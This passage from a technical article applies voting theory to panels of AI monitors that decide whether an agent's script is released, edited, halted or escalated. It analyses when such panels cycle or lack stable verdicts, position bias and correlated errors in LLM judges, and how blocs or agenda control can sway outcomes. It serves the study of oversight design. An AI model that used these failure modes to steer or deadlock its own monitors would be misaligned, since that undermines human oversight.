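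*Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a weak preference from a habit of following position. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers in both orders, choosing independently each time. If it picks its preferred answer with probability p, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. In the study's model, the judge Gemma picks the first answer about 88% of the time, which would make its two choices differ for about 79% of pairs.

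A monitor that chooses options by their position, without judging them, can still pass a test for cycles. If the software always shows the options in the order release, edit, halt, a monitor that always picks the first one shown has a consistent ranking. If the software instead shows the proposed verdict before the current one, the same monitor supports every change, including every step of a cycle, and it opposes every change if the current verdict comes first.

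The software can ask each question with the options in both orders and record a preference only when the two answers agree. A monitor that chooses only by position then has no recorded preferences and can't support a cycle. But it also can't support any change of verdict, so under a fixed quota it counts as a vote against every change.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the order in which two answers are shown matters more than cycles. They tested 13 models on 650 questions with six answers each. When the answers were close, Gemini-2.5-Pro's judgment changed with the order for 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's for 44%. They also counted the fewest judgments, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro the average was 4.1. At least 3.75 of these changes were needed just to make the two orders agree, so few of them can be attributed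 to cycles.

Having a model write its criteria once for each question, before it made any comparisons, reduced the dependence on order by 16%. Human judgments also differed between the two orders for 33% of the close pairs, but different people judged each order, so this figure includes disagreement between people.

### When cyclic preferences do no harm

A panel can still reach a stable verdict when a monitor has cyclic preferences. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* shows that Nakamura's threshold stays the same if each monitor has at least one *top verdict*, meaning one to which it prefers no other.

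For example, a monitor might rank escalate above every other verdict but have cyclic preferences among release, edit and halt. It still has a top verdict, so it meets the condition. A panel of five such monitors with a quota of four always has a stable verdict among these four options.

The proof of Nakamura's theorem that doesn't use cycles still works for such monitors, because it only requires each of them to have a top verdict. It also doesn't require a coalition's members to agree on what should replace the verdict they reject. Kumabe and Mihara use this to define a stricter core, the *core without majority dissatisfaction*. It excludes a verdict whenever every member of some winning coalition prefers another verdict, even if they prefer different ones. When the list has fewer verdicts than the Nakamura number and every monitor has a top verdict, this stricter core is also never empty.

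Their four-option example shows how the two cores differ. To apply it to the customer records case, suppose the panel adds escalate to the original three verdicts and decides by majority. Each monitor prefers its first choice to escalate but has no preference between escalate and the other two. Release, edit and halt still beat one another in a cycle. Escalate is stable because monitor 1 would replace it with release, monitor 2 with edit and monitor 3 with halt, so no two agree on a replacement. But all three prefer another verdict to escalate, so the stricter core excludes it too and is empty. This is possible because the panel has four verdicts and a Nakamura number of 3.

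Kumabe and Mihara concede that letting a coalition reject an option without agreeing on a replacement may lack strong support. They recommend the stricter core mainly when the ordinary core leaves too many options. For an oversight panel, a verdict that no monitor ranks first may be a sensible compromise, especially if that verdict is to ask a human.

The stricter core has a practical advantage, however, because it depends only on the monitors' top verdicts. The software can count these instead of comparing verdicts in pairs, just as it can count first choices when monitors have strict rankings.

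Cyclic preferences can still prevent a panel from reaching its stable verdict through successive challenges. Suppose all five monitors prefer release to edit, edit to halt, and halt to release, and have no preference between escalate and any of these. Escalate is stable because no other verdict beats it, but the panel can't reach it from another verdict because it doesn't beat any of them. A panel that starts at release can instead move to halt, then to edit, then back to release, all by unanimous votes.

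### Monitors without a top verdict

If a monitor has no top verdict, the guarantee can fail even when there are fewer verdicts than the Nakamura number. The panel of five with a quota of four has a Nakamura number of 5. Suppose it has four verdicts, and monitors 1 to 4 each hold a different rotation of the ranking release, edit, escalate, halt. Monitor 5 prefers release to edit, edit to escalate, escalate to halt, and halt to release. Three of the other monitors share each of these preferences, which makes four votes, so every verdict loses to another.

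The stricter condition for panels with f cyclic monitors requires the sum of n − h(x) to be less than n − f, and f therefore needs to count only monitors without a top verdict. With one such monitor, this panel is safe for three verdicts but not for four. A vetoer without a top verdict is a greater problem, because its veto no longer guarantees a stable verdict.

Whether a cyclic monitor has a top verdict depends on where its cycles occur. If it always picks a winner in each pair and there are only three verdicts, any cycle leaves it without a top one. With four verdicts, 40 of the 64 possible patterns of choices contain a cycle, and 32 of those 40 have no top verdict. A monitor that chose at random would therefore rarely benefit from Kumabe and Mihara's result, but one with a clear favourite and a cycle among several similar edits would always benefit.

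The software can detect that a monitor has no top verdict by checking whether every verdict loses at least one comparison. It can then ask the monitor for a complete ranking in a single reply. If that isn't possible, it can treat the monitor as having no preference among the verdicts, which makes all of them top verdicts and restores the guarantee. In the panel of five, the other four monitors would then all have to agree on any change. Removing the fifth monitor and lowering the quota to three would make changes easier, but it would reduce the Nakamura number to 4, and the guarantee would no longer cover four verdicts.

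## Verdicts on a scale and verdicts with several dimensions

Nakamura's theorem requires high quotas because it covers every possible combination of rankings. If the monitors' rankings share a pattern, a bare majority can be enough for a stable verdict. The best-known pattern arises when the verdicts lie on a single scale, such as the number of hours to hold a script before it runs.

### The median verdict

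Suppose each monitor has a favourite delay and likes other delays less the further they are from it in either direction. Its preferences are then *single-peaked*, meaning that a graph of how much it likes each delay would rise to one peak and then fall. The definition doesn't specify how a monitor compares a delay that is too short for it with one that is too long. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, the median favourite is stable under majority rule, however many options there are.

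The median favourite beats any longer delay in a majority vote. The middle monitor and every monitor with a shorter favourite prefer the median, because the longer delay is further from their own favourites, and together these monitors are a majority. The median beats any shorter delay for the same reason, with the middle monitor and those with longer favourites forming the majority.

If five monitors favour delays of 0, 2, 6, 12 and 48 hours, the stable delay is the median, six hours. The average would be 13.6 hours, and the last monitor could raise it to 100 by asking for 480. Exaggerating would not change the median, and asking for less than six hours would move it further from the 48 hours that monitor favours.

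According to Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, the stable verdicts on such a scale under a higher quota q are the qth favourite counting from each end and everything between them. In the example, a quota of four makes every delay from 2 to 12 hours stable, and unanimity extends the range to 0 to 48 hours. The higher quota is unnecessary for stability here, and it makes a poor starting point harder to leave.

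The result also holds for weighted votes and any other proper rule. To find a stable verdict on a finite scale, we can start at the mildest verdict and move up one at a time for as long as the monitors whose favourites lie further up form a winning coalition. Nothing above the stopping point can beat it, because the monitors with favourites above it don't form a winning coalition. The monitors with favourites at or above it do, since otherwise we would have stopped one verdict earlier. Under a proper rule, the monitors with favourites below it therefore can't form one too, so nothing below can beat it.

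A stable verdict can still be guaranteed if a few monitors ignore the scale or have cyclic preferences. In the worst case, these f monitors vote for every change. The median favourite of the other n − f monitors is still stable if the quota q is greater than (n + f)/2, because at most half of those n − f monitors will support any given change from it. With nine monitors, a quota of six allows for two exceptions, however many possible verdicts there are. Without a common scale, the same quota guarantees a stable verdict only when there are two possible verdicts.

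### When the half-measure is the worst verdict

In the customer records case, no ordering of release, edit and halt makes every monitor's preferences single-peaked. A monitor with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one of three verdicts last, and in this case each verdict is last on some monitor's list. Ordering the verdicts by severity puts edit in the middle, for example, but monitor 3 ranks edit last because it would leave two sets of records that become increasingly different.

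Oversight can easily produce such preferences. Suppose a script would fail with a visible error, and the proposed edit suppresses the error message without fixing the fault. A monitor could reasonably prefer either releasing the original script, so that an engineer sees the failure, or halting it, to releasing the edited version. Escalation also has no obvious place on the scale. A monitor that expects the human to approve everything may treat it as close to release, while one that expects a long wait may treat it as close to halt.

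The assumption that rankings are single-peaked also becomes more restrictive as the number of verdicts grows. If ties are excluded, 8 of the 24 rankings of four verdicts are single-peaked on a given scale, compared with 16 of the 120 rankings of five.

A weaker condition is enough under every proper rule. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks strictly below both of the others. Nakamura took this condition from Dummett and Farquharson's *Stability in voting* (1961), and Salles states it in this form in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*.

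The case of three verdicts shows why this works. In a cycle of three, a winning coalition supports each step, and under a proper rule any two of these coalitions share a monitor. A monitor that supports two successive steps ranks all three verdicts in order, with a different verdict last for each of the three pairs of steps. Every verdict is therefore last for some monitor, which the condition forbids.

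Dummett and Farquharson's condition is weaker than Black's partly because it allows more ties. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed. Black's condition permits 8 of them, and Dummett and Farquharson's permits 10. The two additional rankings put one end of the scale first and tie the middle with the other end. For example, a monitor has such a ranking if it prefers to halt a script and considers running it equally unsafe with or without the edit.

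The verdicts also don't need to share a single scale. Suppose monitor 1 ranks the verdicts, from best to worst, as escalate, release, edit, halt, and monitor 2 ranks them as escalate, halt, edit, release. Wherever we put escalate on the scale from release to halt, at least one of these rankings isn't single-peaked. The weaker condition still holds, because neither monitor ranks escalate last, and neither ranks edit last among release, edit and halt. A program can check this condition by looking at every set of three verdicts, and a list of five verdicts has only ten such sets.

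### Whether discussion helps

Discussion might make rankings more single-peaked by leading people to see a choice in the same terms. For example, a group discussing how to generate electricity might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. People in the group could still disagree about which is best.

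*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options before and after the weekend, on a total of 13 issues across the nine polls. For each issue, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common scale.

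That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. On seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, it rose from 49% to 63%. On three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it hardly changed. The share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed to the increase.

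Participants' agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only 4 of the 13 issues. Discussion therefore seems to have given people a common way of describing their disagreement. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, are more doubtful and find that deliberation doesn't always improve a group's preferences.

Even at the improved figure of 63%, more than a third of participants had rankings that did not fit the scale. By the formula above, a group with that many exceptions would need a quota of more than 68% to guarantee a stable choice. Partial agreement on a scale still helps. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) describe simulations by Richard Niemi in which a consistent group ranking became more likely as the single-peaked share grew. A designer of AI monitors could skip the discussion and specify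 the scale in the monitors' instructions, then check how many of their rankings fit it.

### Verdicts with several dimensions

Some verdicts need more than one number to describe them. Suppose a panel sets the severity of a restriction, from 0 (run the script as written) to 10 (block it completely), and its scope, from 0 (this script only) to 10 (all of the agent's jobs). Monitor 1 favours a severity of 2 and a scope of 2, written (2, 2). Monitor 2 favours (8, 2) and monitor 3 favours (5, 8). Given two verdicts, each monitor prefers the one closer to its favourite on the plane.

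Taking the median of each dimension separately gives (5, 2). That verdict isn't stable under majority rule, because monitors 1 and 3 both prefer (3, 3).

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out what quota a panel needs in d dimensions. The possible verdicts must form a bounded region that includes its edges and everything on the straight line between any two verdicts. Each monitor's preferences must be continuous, so they don't jump between neighbouring verdicts, and convex. Preferences are *convex* if a monitor that prefers both y and z to x also prefers every verdict on the line between y and z to x. Under these assumptions, a stable verdict exists for every profile if and only if

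q > dn/(d + 1).

This is the same as d + 1 < n/(n − q). Since d + 1 is a whole number, it is also smaller than n/(n − q) rounded up, which is the Nakamura number. The number of dimensions can therefore be at most the Nakamura number minus two, so d dimensions need as high a quota as a list of d + 1 separate verdicts. Greenberg used his theorem to derive the limit for finite lists under equal quotas the same year Nakamura's theorem appeared. Saari's *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura's to Greenberg's theorems* (2014) gives a common explanation for both theorems and for the effect of single-peaked preferences.

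When preferences depend only on distance, there is a short proof that the limit is enough, and it works for weighted votes too:

1. For each winning coalition, draw the smallest convex region that contains all its members' favourites.
2. If d is at most the Nakamura number minus two, any d + 1 winning coalitions have a common member, so any d + 1 of these regions share a point. By Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry, all the regions then share a point. Call it the centre.
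3. Suppose verdict y beats verdict z. The points closer to y than to z lie on one side of a straight boundary. Some winning coalition has all its favourites on that side, so its whole region lies there, including the centre.
4. Every change of verdict therefore brings the panel closer to the centre. This rules out cycles, and the verdict closest to the centre is stable.

The last step works even if only some points on the plane are possible verdicts, so with distance preferences a panel can choose from a finite list of any length. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this. If the only available verdicts are the four corners of a square, none of them lies between the others, so convex preferences can rank them in any order. The panel then needs a Nakamura number of at least five, as it would for any other list of four verdicts. Convexity also fails for a monitor that prefers both release and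 halt to a half-measure between them.

### Two of three and three of four

Greenberg's condition for two dimensions is a quota of more than two-thirds, so two votes out of three fall just short. When three monitors' favourites form a triangle, any verdict that isn't on the side joining two favourites loses to the nearest point on that side, because that point is closer to both. A stable verdict would therefore have to be on all three sides at once, which is impossible.

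With four monitors and two dimensions, a quota of three votes guarantees a stable verdict. If the four favourites are the corners of a four-sided figure with no inward dent, the point where its diagonals cross is stable. No other point is closer to both ends of a diagonal, so at most one monitor from each diagonal supports a change, which gives at most two of the three votes needed. If one favourite lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that favourite is stable. The monitor that favours it opposes any change, and no other point is closer to all three corners, so the other three monitors never all support the same change. For example, if a fourth monitor favours (5, 4), that verdict is stable under a quota of three.

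In three dimensions, the quota must exceed three-quarters of the panel to guarantee a stable verdict, so a quota of four out of five is enough, but three out of four no longer is.

### Cycles beyond the limit

Without a stable verdict, a panel can end up far from anything its members want. Suppose the three monitors with favourites (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8) start at (5, 4) and accept any change that two of them prefer:

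| Verdict (severity, scope) | Distance from monitor 1's favourite | Distance from monitor 2's favourite | Distance from monitor 3's favourite | Monitors that prefer it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| (5, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 1 and 2 |
| (1, 3) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1 and 3 |
| (10, 8) | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2 and 3 |

After three votes, the panel has blocked the script completely and restricted most of the agent's other jobs, although all three monitors prefer the starting verdict to this one.

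Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 and 1979 that a chain of majority votes can normally lead from any option to any other. This holds on an unbounded plane whenever no option is stable. Someone who knows every voter's preferences and controls the order of proposals could therefore get any outcome they want.

Miller argues that people have exaggerated how chaotic this makes majority rule. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the favourites on either side. A single vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice its radius. With hundreds of voters the yolk is often tiny, so reaching a distant option takes many votes. In the three-monitor example, the radius is about 1.9, so each vote can move the outcome up to 3.7 further out, which is a large step on a scale of 10.

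The size of the steps also matters. People often confuse Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem with McKelvey's, but Schofield's applies to continuous movement. Miller explains that on a plane, such movement can't go far beyond the options that are best for at least some combination of voters, which here form the triangle of favourites. A panel that allows only small amendments can still go round in circles, but it is unlikely to end up at (10, 8).

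### Stable verdicts that survive small changes

A stable verdict may exist even when there are too many dimensions for Greenberg's theorem to guarantee one, but it may depend on a coincidence. Under majority rule with two dimensions, one monitor's favourite is stable if the other monitors' favourites pair up in exactly opposite directions from it. Moving one of those other favourites slightly can leave the panel with no stable verdict.

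*Structural Instability of the Core* (McKelvey and Schofield, 1986) concluded that in a space without boundaries, the core is almost always empty once there are 2q − n + 1 dimensions, and that with one more dimension, cycles come arbitrarily close to every point. *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks, 1995) showed that their proofs were incorrect and corrected the dimensions their method implied.

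Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, then found the exact limits. A voter's favourite can remain stable under small changes if and only if d is at most 2q − n, except under unanimity, where d has no limit. Other points can sometimes remain stable in more dimensions. With 35 voters and a quota of 30, a favourite can remain stable in up to 25 dimensions and another point in up to 26. McKelvey and Schofield's formula had implied that the core would almost always be empty in 26 dimensions.

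With distance preferences and a quota short of unanimity, no other point can outlast a favourite in this way, and if the quota is n − 2 or less, the limit for other points is one dimension lower. The most dimensions in which any stable verdict can survive small changes is therefore 2q − n. The table compares this limit with Greenberg's guarantee:

| Monitors (n) | Quota (q) | Dimensions in which a stable verdict always exists | Dimensions in which one can survive small changes |
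|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| 7 | 5 | up to 2 | up to 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | up to 3 |
| 9 | 7 | up to 3 | up to 5 |

A panel of nine with a quota of six is thus not guaranteed a stable verdict in two dimensions, but it can have one that doesn't depend on a coincidence. Schofield, Grofman and Feld, in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, likewise find that two-thirds and three-quarters rules have useful stability properties when there are only a few dimensions.

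Saari offers an intuitive reason for the number 2q − n. If q voters support the current option, the other n − q need to win over 2q − n of them to replace it. He suggests that a separate issue is needed to tempt each potential defector, so instability requires about as many issues as defectors. His example is the two-thirds rule for electing popes, which the Third Lateran Council adopted in 1179 after several disputed elections. Under this rule, a rival would have to win over at least half of the pope's original supporters.

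A designer can also reduce the number of dimensions by linking them. If scope must rise in step with severity, all the verdicts lie on a straight line. If each monitor also ranks verdicts lower the further they are from its first choice, its preferences are single-peaked along that line, and majority rule is enough to guarantee a stable verdict. However, the panel can no longer choose a severe restriction on one script alone.

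### Monitors that leave options unranked

Greenberg's quota approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. In *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, Crès and Tvede (2025) describe a way to keep majority rule that relies on voters having no preference between many of the options. They also cite a result by Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff that a 64% majority is enough in any number of dimensions if voters' characteristics follow one of a broad class of distributions. With only a handful of monitors, we can't rely on a smooth distribution.

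Crès and Tvede's condition concerns the directions in which a voter would support a change. From any current option, all the options that a voter prefers must lie inside a cone with its tip at that option. Let α be the angle between the cone's central line and its edge. Ordinary distance preferences can fill almost a half-space, which corresponds to an α of 90°. Under majority rule, a stable option exists if every voter's α is less than

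arcsin √((d + 1)/(2d)).

This limit is 90° in one dimension, 60° in two and about 55° in three. It never falls below 45°, so any angle under 45° works in any number of dimensions.

The proof starts from the fact that two majorities always share a member. Any two options that beat the current one therefore lie in the same voter's cone, and the angle between them is less than 2α. If α is below the limit, a theorem about enclosing points in a ball implies that all the options that beat the current one lie strictly on one side of a plane through it. A fixed-point theorem by David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell then guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten. The argument uses only the overlap between majorities, so it should work for any proper rule.

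Monitors would have such preferences if they ignored small improvements. Suppose a monitor supports a change only if the change reduces the verdict's distance from the monitor's favourite by a minimum percentage. By Crès and Tvede's formula for voters who find it burdensome to consider alternatives, a minimum of 14% brings α just below 60°, which is enough in two dimensions. A minimum of 30% brings α below 45°, which is enough in any number of dimensions.

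For the three monitors that ended up at (10, 8), a verdict of about (5, 3.7) is stable under the 14% rule. This is near the triangle's Fermat point, where the lines to the three favourites meet at 120°. Each monitor supports only changes within 60° of the direction towards its own favourite, so no two monitors support the same change. Crès and Tvede suspect that 60° is enough in any number of dimensions, but haven't proved it.

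Less indecision may be enough for a stable verdict when voters' favourites are not arranged in the worst possible way. Crès and Tvede simulated voters with favourites at random points on a circle. The centre was stable for angles up to 67° on average with 50 voters and up to 80° with 300.

This approach makes the panel less responsive, much as a higher quota does. Under the 30% rule, the panel would not adopt a new verdict even if it were 20% closer to every monitor's preferred verdict.

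## How often panels would cycle, and what correlated monitors change

The Nakamura number determines whether any profile can leave a panel without a stable verdict, but not how often such profiles occur. Estimates of that frequency usually start by assuming that each monitor is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others.

Three monitors can rank three verdicts without ties in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Majority rule cycles only if each monitor's ranking is a different rotation of the same circular order. There are two circular orders and six ways to distribute the rotations among the monitors, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

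Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the probabilities that some option wins a majority against every other. The table converts them into the chance that a panel has no stable verdict under majority rule:

| Monitors | 3 verdicts | 4 verdicts | 5 verdicts | 6 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
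| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 28.1% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% |

Adding verdicts raises the chance more than adding monitors does. With ten verdicts and a very large panel, it reaches 49%. The figures for three verdicts are well below the 25% that would result if a separate coin toss decided each pairwise vote, because each monitor's own ranking has no cycles, which tends to make the majority results consistent with each other.

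Raising the quota makes cycles much rarer, even when it leaves the Nakamura number unchanged, as going from five to six does for nine monitors. With a quota of six, a cycle among three verdicts needs six votes for each of its three steps, or 18 in all. A monitor with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the steps, so all nine must support exactly two. Only three rankings do this for a given cycle, and exactly three monitors must hold each one. Of about ten million possible profiles, 3,360 meet this condition, or about 0.03%, compared with 7.8% that cycle under a quota of five.

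Majority cycles are more likely on long lists of free-form edits. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows, by splitting the options into small separate groups that each have a fixed chance of forming one. With three monitors, a group of three options has a 12/216 chance, so a list of 30 edits has at least about a 44% chance of containing a cycle. The panel may still have a stable verdict outside the cycle.

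Majority rule does far worse when verdicts vary in two dimensions, such as severity and scope. If an odd number of monitors, three or more, have favourites at random points on a plane, the probability of a stable verdict is zero. *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) proves that for an even number of monitors, 2m, the probability is at most 2 × m!/mᵐ. This holds for any distribution of favourites, as long as they are independent and don't concentrate on any line. The bound is 19% for eight monitors and 3% for twelve.

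### Why equal likelihood is artificial

Monitors are unlikely to rank verdicts at random. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves that random rankings make cycles most likely for three options and very large groups. If all rankings are equally common in the population from which voters are drawn, every pair of options is exactly tied in that population, so chance decides every majority in the sample. If the population leans one way on even one pair, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows, unless the population's own majorities already cycle.

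Small panels don't have this protection. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population that would work like this with three options: just over half rank them release, edit, halt, and just under a quarter hold each of the two rotations (edit, halt, release and halt, release, edit). About three-quarters of the population then prefer release to edit, about three-quarters prefer edit to halt, and a bare majority prefers release to halt. A panel drawn at random from this population cycles if most of its members prefer halt to release but the other two majorities hold. This happens to about 19% of panels of three and 40% of panels of nine, far more than with random rankings.

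Designers also write each monitor's instructions rather than drawing monitors from a population, and the same instructions tend to produce the same conflict on similar requests. The three monitors in the customer records case would cycle on every request where task completion, reversibility and consistency conflict in the same way. Their failure rate would depend on how often agents make such requests.

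### Cycles in human votes

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether cycles occur in practice. William Riker claimed in 1958 that amendments to a US farm spending bill had formed one, and in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) he argued that cycles let politicians manipulate results by controlling the agenda or raising new issues. Harrison-Trainor lists similar findings from the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases and others in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that almost none of them was a real cycle. Legislative records can't easily settle the dispute because they show only the votes members took, so researchers have to infer how members ranked everything else.

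Surveys avoid this problem by asking about every option. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys of 424,413 people after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections had a majority winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had none, and its cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

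They also looked for cycles below the winner. Only 5 of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates (0.06%) formed one, compared with the 8.8% that random rankings would produce in very large groups. In the earlier literature, they found only two national elections that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. People tend to dislike parties that are far from them on the left-right scale, so they seldom rank a centrist party last. This can prevent cycles even when preferences aren't perfectly single-peaked.

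Even close results didn't produce cycles. In the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But the only strict ranking that helps reverse both puts GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and about 5% of respondents held it. Adding people with other rankings would usually help one reversal and either hinder the other or not affect it.

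These findings are weak evidence about AI panels. The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents, so chance affected their majorities much less than it would in a panel of nine. Monitors may also lack anything like the left-right scale. And the parties on the ballot were fixed, whereas Riker's argument was partly about people who add options, as an agent does when it submits a modified script.

### When metrics vote

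*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies AI benchmarks in a setting closer to a panel of specialised monitors, although the voters that rank the language models are metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length. It uses published results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

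The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects (89%), but the share of votes that cycle could be much smaller. For each subject, they searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, and every set of three models with complete data. Six metrics make 20 sets of three and 22 models make 1,540, so each subject had about 30,800 combinations, and one cycle among them was enough for the subject to count. If one combination in 10,000 cycled, and the combinations were independent, about 95% of subjects would have at least one cycle.

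Gordienko and colleagues also report actual rates from a separate test, in which they fixed the sets of models and metrics in advance. With three models and three metrics, 1.7% of profiles cycled, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. Across all 198,702 profiles, which included larger sets, 93.65% produced a consistent majority ranking, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

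Cycles were much more common when the metrics used as voters measured different things. Three measures of accuracy always produced a consistent ranking. Replacing one of them with an efficiency metric left 0.06% of profiles without a consistent ranking, and using two efficiency metrics raised that to 19%. When the metrics were accuracy, speed and length, no model beat all the others in 16% of profiles.

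Different scoring methods don't always produce cycles, however. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) ranked four models under 45 scoring policies and found no cycles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the others under a majority of the policies. A panel is similarly unlikely to cycle over a request for which one verdict is clearly best.

### Nine judges with about two votes

AI monitors may agree more often than independent voters would because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All nine are now at least about a year old.

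In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. People had agreed strongly on a third of the pairs, moderately on another third, and weakly on the rest.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8%. To estimate how accurate a panel of independent judges would have been, Kohli measured how often each model confused one answer with another on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated votes with these errors made independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The shared difficulty of the items accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the real and simulated panels.

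All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

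k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same items would provide nearly six effective votes.

The obvious remedies did little to help. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Established methods for weighting or combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a designer wouldn't know in advance which judge was best.

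Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the most common human answer isn't always the only defensible one. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because the models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other researchers have found similar overlap. Kohli reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models from different families give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

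Monitors that see one another's votes could also become correlated by copying. If monitor 3 in the customer records case saw monitor 1's ranking and adopted it, release would have two votes out of three against any alternative. This would remove the cycle, but it would also remove the only ranking that accounted for the risk of changing records in the middle of the day. Collecting all the rankings before revealing any prevents copying, but it doesn't correct errors that the models already share.

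### What blocs do to stability

A *bloc* is a group of monitors that always vote alike, for instance because they share a base model. Merging monitors into blocs can raise the Nakamura number or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. After a merger, the only coalitions that can form contain either the whole bloc or none of it, and any that win were already winning before. Any collection of these winning coalitions without a common member was therefore also possible before the merger, so the size of the smallest such collection, which is the Nakamura number, can't fall.

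The effect depends on the sizes of the blocs. With a quota of six, a winning coalition can outvote at most three of the nine monitors, and a bloc must fit entirely inside one of these outvoted groups:

| How the nine monitors divide | Nakamura number |
|---|---|
| Nine separate monitors | 3 |
| One bloc of three, six separate monitors | 3 |
| Three blocs of three | 3 |
| Four pairs, one separate monitor | 4 |
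| One bloc of four, five separate monitors | infinite |

If four monitors always agree, the other five can't reach the quota without them. The bloc has a veto, so its first choice is always stable. A designer who meant to give nobody a veto may not notice that four near-copies together have one. A bloc of six could impose any verdict by itself.

A panel with three blocs of three monitors behaves like the three-monitor majority panel and can cycle in the same way. Running three copies of each monitor from the customer records case would therefore triple the cost without removing the cycle.

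Blocs are an unreliable source of stability. The veto in the last row lasts only as long as all four monitors rank the verdicts the same way. If an update changes one monitor's ranking, the remaining bloc of three has no veto and the Nakamura number returns to 3. Even correlation as strong as Kohli found doesn't make a panel into a single bloc, since his nine judges disagreed to some extent on 681 of the 1,000 items.

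Partial agreement makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose each of three monitors has an independent 50% chance of following a shared ranking and otherwise ranks three verdicts at random. A cycle is impossible if two or more follow the shared ranking, which happens half the time. The probability of a cycle therefore falls from 5.6% to 2.8%, but the Nakamura number is still 3.

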